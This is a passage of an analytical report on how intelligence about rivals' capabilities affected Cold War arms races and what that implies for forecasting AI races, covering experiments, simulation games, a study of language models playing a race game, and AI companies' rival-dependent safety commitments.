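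There had already been a similar scare about bombers. In 1956 the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with about 100 modern long-range M-4 bombers. According to Muszyński-Sulima, photographs of the major airfields from U-2 spy planes showed none. But the flights broke international law, so Eisenhower couldn't show Congress the evidence. Congress doubted what it couldn't check and kept military budgets high.

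In February 1960 the CIA estimated that, as early as 1961, the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs able to reach the United States. The first Corona spy satellite to return film did so that August. In September 1961 US intelligence officially cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though Muszyński-Sulima dates the cut to a month after the first film. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that it took him about three weeks in office to learn that the claim was wrong. Kennedy had relied on a leaked Air Force report, while the CIA had a different one. In another interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara says that he only later understood that there had been two estimates.

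According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

McNamara explained in an interview with the National Security Archive that officials were planning seven years ahead. They didn't know what the Soviet Union intended to build, so they estimated what it could build and planned for that. A country with 4 missiles and factories able to make 150 a year could have more than 1,000 in seven years, and knowing the exact current number does little to rule that out. McNamara said the Soviet Union then used less than its full capacity, which left the United States with more missiles than it needed. He believed this surplus eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up.

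In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara argued that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case", and that the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended. A planner who assumes the worst will respond strongly to news that a rival could do more, but barely to news that it has done less.

Domestic politics also influenced the number. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a nuclear policy blog, quotes Bundy as saying that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number acceptably large, and that he could not have shown it was strategically necessary. We don't know how many missiles the United States would have built without satellite intelligence. Some generals wanted thousands more, so the intelligence may have limited the buildup without stopping it.

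### A secret programme justified by a secret that did not exist

Leaders of the Soviet biological weapons programme acted on a false belief about the United States for much longer. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and both countries signed the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own work. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he toured American sites as part of a Soviet delegation and found no offensive programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia ordered the remaining offensive work to end in 1992.

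Fear of the Americans seems to have made the work more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's scientists, gave their rival's potential to catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues give the year as 1982.)

Inspections in the 1970s might have shown Soviet officials that there was no secret American programme to race against. But it's hard to say whether they would have stopped their own. Belief in the American programme protected their budgets, and an officer who doubted it had little to gain by speaking up. By the time they learned the truth, the Soviet Union was collapsing and could no longer pay for much of its programme.

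### Satellites and the agreements that protected them

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two superpowers would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's planes photograph them. Khrushchev refused. Muszyński-Sulima suggests that the Soviet Union had less to gain because its spies already had good access to the American government. The refusal also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states resist inspections that would help an attacker.

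Two years later Sputnik flew over the United States without American permission, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to object when American satellites flew over Soviet territory. By 1972 American satellites had taken more than 860,000 photographs of the Soviet Union and its allies.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that this made war less likely. In the early 1950s Truman seriously considered a preventive attack, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, urged the government to consider striking first. Poor intelligence made their fears worse. After the satellites showed that Soviet forces were much smaller than American ones, serious talk of a preventive attack faded. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, clouds hid Cuba from one satellite sent to photograph it, but pictures of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations there. Kennedy could therefore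 judge that the Soviet Union was not getting ready for a major war.

The Cuban evidence is especially useful because it is about conduct. Kennedy needed to know what Soviet forces were doing that week, and the photographs helped him stay calm. It is harder to credit satellites with ending talk of preventive war, because the Soviet Union was also acquiring missiles that could survive a first strike, and fear of retaliation could have had the same effect. Muszyński-Sulima's evidence is nearly all American because Russian archives remain mostly closed. Americans were learning that they were far ahead, so the same photographs would have reassured Soviet leaders less.

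Satellites could also have helped an attacker. The R-7 needed 24 hours of preparation before launch, and Muszyński-Sulima notes that an American government that saw the preparations could have opened talks or struck first. The first American satellites designed to detect launches directly often mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles, and a panicked government might have acted on such a mistake.

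By 1967, according to a document from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, President Johnson was saying publicly that satellites showed him how many missiles the enemy had. He valued this knowledge at ten times the cost of the whole space programme. In June of that year, according to the National Security Archive (2021), McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were destabilising. Such defences could lead a country to think it could attack and survive the retaliation.

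In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in one treaty and froze their numbers of missile launchers in another agreement. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and not to deliberately hide its launchers from them. Both governments had decided that it was in their interest for the rival to see their forces clearly. These agreements are the best historical evidence that knowledge of a rival's forces can help two enemies agree to limit their weapons.

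The agreements covered only what satellites could count. A satellite photograph shows a silo but not how many warheads its missile carries. After 1972 both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising while the number of launchers stayed under its limit. McNamara had anticipated this difficulty in a draft memorandum to President Johnson. He reported no sign of Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but warned that the Americans might not detect such a programme until about three years before it was deployed in large numbers.

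Open Skies returned as a treaty in 1992, after the Cold War. Members could fly unarmed planes over one another at short notice, and any member could obtain the pictures, including countries with no satellites of their own. Forethought worries that the richest actors will get the best forecasts, and the treaty is one model for sharing what they learn. But it depended on goodwill, and the United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of breaking the rules. Russia left the following year.

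### Forecasts that were too low

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that, for much of the 1960s, US intelligence agencies had repeatedly forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. The bomber and missile gaps, by contrast, have left an impression that these agencies always exaggerate.

According to McNamara's memorandum, the official intelligence estimate of 1965 put the Soviet force in fiscal year 1968 at 514 to 582 launchers, but he expected 600 to 700, nearly a fifth more. In 1964 the CIA had been confident that the Soviet Union had no more than 197 missiles able to reach the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500, and the United States had 1,054.

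Someone in 1965 who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming forecasts would have been badly wrong. When the Soviet force overtook theirs, the Americans added warheads but not launchers. McNamara's worst-case planning had left them with so many missiles that an underestimate was no emergency. That safety margin was expensive and, if McNamara is right, also helped cause the Soviet build-up.

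### Satellites and disputes between states

Individual cases can't show whether better intelligence usually keeps the peace. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) look for a general pattern by combining data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with a record of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. These disputes range from threats of force to open fighting. In their article for the Lowy Institute, they argue that satellites make surprise attacks harder, which makes invasion less attractive, and that the spread of satellites appears to have made the world more peaceful.

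The effect of satellites is difficult to separate from other differences between countries, because most of the early owners also had nuclear weapons. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to satellites, a nuclear-armed country has a 1% chance of being in a serious dispute each year and any other country has a 3% chance. If only nuclear-armed countries own satellites, satellites will seem to reduce disputes by two thirds even though they have no effect. Statistical controls can help, but they require enough satellite owners without nuclear weapons for a comparison, and there were few before 2010.

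Even if satellites do reduce disputes, that wouldn't show whether they slow or intensify arms races. Fewer invasions can coincide with faster arms building, as in the United States between 1961 and 1965. Satellites also don't always deter invasions. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, although commercial satellites had photographed its troops massing at the border for months. Gartzke and Early stress a different benefit, the help that such images have given Ukraine's defenders.

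### Four historical races

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, knowing the size of the gap between them calms rivals that are far apart and alarms those that are close. They illustrate this with four historical cases, sorted by the size of the gap and by whether states could see it.

| What states knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The ICBM race: high risk |
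| Everyone's capability | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The ICBM race fits the model least well of the four. The Americans thought they were far behind when they were ahead by ten to one. The model assumes that states make no systematic errors about their rivals, but the Americans had overestimated Soviet forces. Learning that they were ahead should have calmed them, but most of the building came afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish races for a new technology from races to accumulate existing weapons, and going from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 looks more like the second kind.

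The space race fits better. Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and they rushed. But their failed launch in December 1957 threatened nobody outside the launch site, so the case shows a race speeding up but provides little evidence about the danger. The Americans may also have reacted quickly because they were surprised, having previously underestimated the Soviet programme.

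South Africa built six bombs in secret between the late 1970s and 1990, and no rival responded by building its own. (These were fission weapons, simpler than the thermonuclear bombs that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.) This suggests that hiding a capability can prevent a race. But the gap in capability may not have been small, since the relevant powers included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were decades ahead. South Africa wanted secrecy because it feared isolation and retaliation, and the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel.

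The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that countries such as Argentina and Brazil stay out of the race because everyone can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers. But Argentina and Brazil mainly worried about each other, and they were roughly level. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. According to the table, close rivals who could see each other clearly should have raced, but Argentina and Brazil used that visibility to stop.

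Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the Manhattan Project separately, and it is closer to their model. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear whether more money would bring a bomb closer. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and spending rose sharply, reaching 0.4% of US output by 1944. A better forecast of the technology helped turn research into a crash programme, without any new information about Germany.

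The paper also uses the project as an example of sacrificing safety. Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and others were still uneasy when the first test went ahead in July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so the race with Germany can't explain why the government didn't wait longer.

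### Why good news rarely stopped a programme

American leaders acted quickly on bad news about their rivals. Strauss called for the hydrogen bomb 12 days after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, and Truman approved it within four months. Officials took a year or more to believe good news about the German bomb effort and Soviet missiles, and neither of the corresponding American programmes shrank.

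Secrecy partly explains why the U-2's photographs did not do more to restrain the American build-up. Khrushchev's boasts and Sputnik were public, but the photographs that contradicted the Air Force's estimates were secret. A senator who demanded more bombers in 1957 had no way to learn that he was wrong, because Eisenhower could not tell him. Forecasts that the whole legislature could read and check might have been more effective than the photographs.

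Governments also wanted a lead for its own sake. The National Security Archive's documents on the 1960s show that neither superpower would accept inferiority and that both looked for an advantage. Strauss wanted the hydrogen bomb "to stay ahead". A government with that aim will treat news of its lead as a success to protect, and a rival's weakness gives it no reason to slow down.

Beliefs about rivals had more influence before a programme had begun. Germany's belief that nobody would build a bomb helped to keep its own project small, and Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority while he thought the Soviet one was slow. At that stage, the programmes had no large factories, careers or allies in Congress to keep them going. In both cases, though, the government felt little urgency because it underestimated its rival, and accurate information would have changed that.

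These cases probably make intelligence look worse than it is, because historians write about the major programmes that went ahead. A government that received reassuring news and never started a programme leaves much less to study, and Argentina and Brazil would attract more attention if they had built bombs.

### Counting missiles and judging AI progress

Satellites worked well on missiles because missiles are large and take a long time to install. An analyst who counted the silos knew a good deal about the threat, and the count was still roughly right months later. Satellites can also find data centres, but this reveals less about AI capabilities, because the same computers may train a mediocre model or an excellent one. Estimates of AI capabilities can also go out of date sooner, as when DeepSeek released its answer to OpenAI's o1 within four months.

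The failed forecasts of the first Soviet bomb are a closer comparison. Soviet security kept analysts from seeing the work, so they estimated progress from its inputs, chiefly uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western countries restricted exports of the relevant equipment. The analysts believed these measures were working, and then assumed that the Soviet programme would take about as long as the American one had from the same point.

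Steury shows that this left out the poorer but usable ore the Soviet Union was mining in the Urals. The Soviets also had German scientists, stolen American secrets and the certainty that a bomb could work, which the Manhattan Project had lacked.

Analysts even had direct evidence against the ore estimates. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was producing very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. By early 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Thirty tons of calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that the known ore reserves could not support a programme of that size. They trusted the reserve estimates over the calcium reports and concluded that the Soviet effort was going badly.

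Anyone who forecasts a rival's AI progress from its known supply of chips could repeat this mistake. Export controls on chips resemble the restrictions on uranium, and forecasters may assume too readily that they work. The rival may also have found more efficient methods, learned from published or stolen research, or gained confidence from a competitor's success. A forecast based only on chips could become more precise every year as the chip counts improved and still get the date wrong. The lesson from Bitterfeld is that forecasters should give weight to evidence that doesn't fit their main estimate, even when that estimate rests on better data.

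AI capabilities are in one respect easier to assess than nuclear weapons were, because companies sell their models and outsiders can test what a rival has released. The CIA in 1948 had no Soviet bomb to examine. Unreleased models are harder to assess. Fermi and Rabi's pledge might have held without inspectors because other countries could detect a bomb test from far away, but a company can test its most dangerous model inside its own building, so a ban on such tests would need inspectors on site.

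An agreement between AI rivals might therefore begin, like those of 1972, with what outsiders can count, such as the number of chips in very large data centres. The parties should then expect competition to shift to whatever is not being counted, as it did from missiles to warheads. For AI, that would probably be better training methods.

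## Experiments, contests and simulation games

No government has run the same arms race both with and without satellites, but experimenters could make a similar comparison because they decide what each player sees. However, the best laboratory study of an AI race shows every player everything. The studies that hide or reveal a rival's progress measure how hard people work and give them no option to cut safety.

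### An AI race for a two-pound prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player whose company had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

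Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 20% chance of a setback.

These rules resemble the most dangerous case in the race models. A lead of half a step won the whole prize, so the race was completely decisive. In a race of nine rounds (the average) with a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can do the same, tie and earn 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins outright and earns about 99 points on average, with a 10% chance of a setback. The loser gets about 9 points, so losing is nearly as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9.

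Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect the player's choices. The data supported neither prediction. The table gives the average points for a nine-round race and the share of Unsafe choices that real players made from the second round on.

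| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two cautious players, yet people chose Unsafe as often as they did when it was 60%. In several of the race models, a convincing forecast that the technology is more dangerous than people thought makes competitors more careful. The players in this experiment hardly responded to a large increase in danger, although they may not have worked out what it meant for them.

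Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was only 10%, and the difference was statistically significant. But the experimenters added the 10% group months later, after seeing the earlier results. South Africans made up 69% of that group and 23% of the 60% group, so part of the difference could come from who took part.

### How players responded to a rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such a search is more likely to turn up flukes than a test planned in advance, and they label the results exploratory.

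The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%. In the experimenters' preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller, at about 1.3 times the odds, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

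The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This effect was significant in only one of the two full models, the one that also accounts for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. When the experimenters estimated a single effect of position for all players, it was close to zero, with leaders again slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

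One reason for this muddle is that choosing Unsafe tends to put players ahead, so leaders will include many reckless players even if nobody reacts to being ahead or behind.

The rules also gave laggards a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. A loser could never suffer a setback, so a player who felt sure of losing earned more by choosing Unsafe in every remaining round. But an AI company that has fallen behind would be hurt by an accident it caused, whether or not it could still win.

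The bigger limitation for forecasting is that every player saw the rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and progress. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival's position when they can see it, but not whether they would have been more careful without that information.

The strong reaction to a rival's choices doesn't settle this either. If players choose Unsafe 50% of the time after a Safe choice by the rival and 65% of the time after an Unsafe one, the overall rate levels off at about 59%, close to the 58% in the data. If the choices are hidden, but each player correctly guesses that the rival chooses Unsafe 59% of the time and responds in proportion, the overall rate is still 59%. Visibility would then make some pairs more cautious and others more reckless, without changing the average.

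Fernández Domingos and Han may be right to suggest that transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, but their players already had complete transparency and still chose Unsafe in most rounds. The players could not talk or make agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing a rival's conduct helps because each firm can make its own restraint depend on it. Some of the players seem to have done something similar by copying the rival's last choice, but two players who copy each other can get stuck in Unsafe as easily as in Safe.

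Earlier tournament experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han give some reason to expect competitors who are behind to take more risks. People often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took nearly everything. The closest predecessor they cite is a 2002 experiment by Daniel Zizzo, who had people compete repeatedly for a patent without being sure how fast research would advance. They say that in such studies a risky action rarely both speeds up progress and builds up danger, as cutting corners on safety would.

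### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game and compared them with the human players. For each, they also trained a statistical model to predict the next choice from five facts, such as the rival's last choice and the gap, and measured which fact helped most.

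| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | The gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clearly |
| People | 56% | The rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

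(For Claude Opus 5, the rival's last choice also scored highly, but only because both copies of the model chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.)

GPT-5.4-nano and people chose Unsafe about equally often, but for different reasons. About half of the model's games fitted none of the common patterns of play. So a language model that matches people on average may still react differently from them to news about a rival.

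Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When told to play an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think the order reversed because the copies that had taken more risks had moved into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human data.

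The instructions had a far larger effect than the position. Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told to play the most risk-loving type of executive than when told to play the most cautious. If a company asked an AI system how to respond to a forecast of a rival's progress, the company's description of its own attitude to risk might influence the answer more than the forecast.

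Pham and colleagues' checks show why it would be unwise to replace people with language models and rerun the race with different information. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The newer models in the table probably do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not test them.

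The study also compared players with a theoretical model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The model predicts Unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. Forecasters should probably not assume that a company will respond to new information about danger in the way that is best in theory.

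### Contests with and without a leaderboard

Contest organisers need to decide whether to show competitors how they are doing, and economists have studied this by varying the information competitors receive.

Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction contests, shows a public leaderboard while a contest is running. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2018) used data from 55 Kaggle contests to estimate a model of how contestants decide whether to keep working. They then calculated what would happen if the organisers changed the prizes, limited entry or hid the leaderboard. The information contestants received affected the results more than prizes or entry limits did. In the later published version, they added experiments with student competitions, which is important because the Kaggle estimates depend on a model of contests that never took place.

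Theory alone doesn't determine whether a leaderboard should increase effort, since some contestants who are behind will give up and others will work harder. Besides showing rank, a leaderboard can reveal that a better method exists, if the top score is far above what anyone thought possible. OpenAI's rivals learned the same thing from the release of o1.

A simple contest shows how clearer forecasts of a rival's capabilities can either intensify or ease a race. Suppose two contestants pay for random draws, each producing an idea with a quality between 0 and 100, and the best idea wins £100. One contestant has drawn nothing useful and can afford one more draw. Her rival has drawn twice.

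If a draw costs £5 and she can't see her rival's score, she should draw, because her chance of beating both of the rival's ideas is one in three, which is worth about £33. If a leaderboard shows that the rival has 97, her chance is 3% and she should stop. At that price, the leaderboard can only reduce effort. But if a draw costs £40, she should stop when she can't see the score and continue if a leaderboard shows the rival at 50. As with preventive attacks, the effect of the information depends on what she would have done without it.

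Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied a contest like this one in theory and in the laboratory. In theory, when the contest has a fixed end date, a public leaderboard can lead to fewer draws and a worse winning idea, and their experiment largely supported this. Leaders searched less than followers, and both searched less as the leader's best idea improved. With less time left, a smaller lead was enough to discourage a follower.

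The last finding matters for AI because a timeline forecast can work like an end date. A company that learns it is six months behind may keep trying until it sees a second forecast that the decisive system is only a year away, and then may give up or look for a shortcut.

In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) found that how laggards responded depended on the prize. They ran two-period contests with either a small prize in each period or a single large prize based on both. The single prize produced more total effort, though the increase was smaller than theory predicted. Being behind intimidated contestants when there was a single prize, but when each period had its own prize, those who were behind worked harder than leaders who had put in the same effort in the first period.

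Klein and Schmutzler varied the prizes, not the information, but their result suggests that the same forecast of the gap between rivals could have opposite effects on two companies, depending on what each believes about the stakes. A company that sees AI as a long series of products, each with its own customers, may respond to an unfavorable forecast by working harder on the next release. A company that expects one decisive winner may conclude from the same forecast that it has lost.

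Hudja and colleagues' contestants could respond to bad news only by searching less, whereas a laggard building dangerous technology could also skip safety tests. Players in the human AI race experiment had that option, but the gap between them wasn't hidden. Neither kind of study can therefore show whether bad news would make such a laggard give up or risk skipping the tests.

### What facilitators saw in Intelligence Rising

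Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of AI over the next decade or more. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects the reflections of three people who ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to use its research capacity and takes two other actions, which can be anything from passing a law to blockading Taiwan. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

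Unusually, the game lets players use espionage, treaties and war. Its facilitators report that when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In the facilitators' example, China and the Chinese company Tencent learn, from published research or spying, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to the most advanced form of AI in the game, and they launch a joint cyberattack. This is the commitment problem. The facilitators think the runner-up attacks because it has no assurance that it will keep its independence after the leader wins, and they now regard a prior agreement guaranteeing that independence as critical.

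Secrecy did not keep the games peaceful either. Players stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game, and those who had not secured their systems often found out near the end that a rival had everything they had built. Teams regularly promised one thing in public and did another in private. The facilitators also thought that military build-ups were less destabilising than cyber build-ups. They suggest this may be partly because everyone could see military forces while teams could hide cyber capabilities, and partly because players saw cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms.

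Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI together. When they did, the facilitator privately asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when teams had put more effort into verification. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry at the end usually failed. The best results came when players recognised the danger early and built trust over many turns. No team ever delayed using its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

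If these observations are right, they fit theories of preventive war, which predict that late news of a rival's progress is more dangerous than early news.

But facilitators' recollections are weak evidence. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they reconstructed much of the rest from memory, after years of discussing the games with each other. They report frequencies in phrases such as "quite a few games". They also don't say how often companies raced when research was secret, so we can't tell whether publishing the research affected how often companies raced.

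The rules also shaped the story. Teams had victory conditions, and the designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality and set up the game so that companies would race unless governments acted. The facilitator decided how easy it was to cheat. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where people tend to know the arguments about AI races well. Some players may have raced because companies do so in the stories they had read.

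The game is more useful for suggesting possibilities than for measuring how likely they are. For example, someone designing a forecasting tool might not otherwise have considered that a rival could use a forecast to decide when to steal the leader's work.

### The missing experiment

The most useful next experiment would keep the two-company race and change what the players know. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the extensions they would like to see. Six versions of the experiment would address most of the questions the theories raise.

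| What players see | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Only their own progress | How people race under private information |
| A rough estimate of the gap | Whether an inaccurate forecast is better or worse than none |
| The exact gap, shown to one player only | What happens if only the richer side can afford forecasts |
| The exact gap, which both know the other can see | The effect of common knowledge |
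| The rival's past choices but not the gap | Whether news of conduct is safer than news of capability |
| Everything | The original experiment, for comparison |

The rules would need a few changes. The experimenter should assign head starts at random, because otherwise the reckless players will be the ones in front. A head start of half a step would make a close race. With a head start of eight steps, a player who always chose Unsafe could overtake a Safe leader only if the race lasted at least 17 rounds, which would happen about 7% of the time. A disaster should hurt both players, so that a player who is behind has something to lose by gambling. In some sessions, a higher score should improve the odds of winning without guaranteeing it, because the race models give different results when luck matters.

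In a completely decisive race with high enmity, those models predict that showing players the exact gap will make them choose Unsafe more often when the race is close and less often when it isn't. If people also chose Unsafe more often after learning they were eight steps behind, the second half of that prediction would be wrong, and Stafford and colleagues' worry that laggards will gamble would look more serious.

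Further versions could let the players agree beforehand on a number of Safe rounds, then reveal each choice immediately, two rounds late or four rounds late. These versions could test Fudenberg and Koh's surprising claim that faster detection sometimes prevents rivals from stopping together, but the rules would have to prevent players from restarting once they stop, as firms can't in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

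None of this would cost much. Given how much players varied in the original experiment, detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in Unsafe choices would take roughly 70 to 90 pairs per version. Six versions, each run with close and wide gaps, would need at most about 2,200 people. The original players received no more than £7 each, so paying 2,200 people at that rate would cost around £15,000.

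Strangers playing for £2 are a poor guide to how often an AI company would cut its tests. But they might show whether publishing the exact gap is more dangerous than publishing a rough one, or whether news of a rival's restraint makes people more careful. If results differed greatly between versions, someone could repeat the experiment with officials or managers at AI companies, who might associate a half-step head start with a rival they know.

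## How AI companies and governments use estimates of rivals' progress

OpenAI has twice written down what it would do if a rival came close, and Anthropic has done so once. Each commitment depends on the company's judgment of what its rivals have built or are about to build, so a better forecast could change what the commitment requires.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI worried in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

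Under a clause in OpenAI's charter, the company would keep competing if an accurate forecast gave a rival a 20% chance of building AGI within two years. At 60%, it would have to stop, but only if it considered the rival value-aligned. A forecast that a distrusted rival was just as close wouldn't trigger the clause, and might give OpenAI a reason to speed up. The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. If the forecast gave OpenAI a 60% chance as well, the charter wouldn't settle who should step aside.

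OpenAI may no longer hold itself to the promise. Its chief executive left it out of a new list of commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) interpreted the omission as the end of the promise, though Altman did not say he was withdrawing it.

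OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that its models need before release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

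A forecast alone can't trigger this clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lets the company lower its own requirements only after a rival has released a model. But a forecast that a careless rival will release a dangerous model in two months would give OpenAI time to prepare the case for lowering them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would still allow a large drop. If the rival's safeguards rated 20 out of 100 and OpenAI's rated 80, OpenAI could drop to 30 and keep its promise. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

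*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment. It argued that if it slowed down and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. One of its executives, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

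Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments about competitors. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the commitments apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

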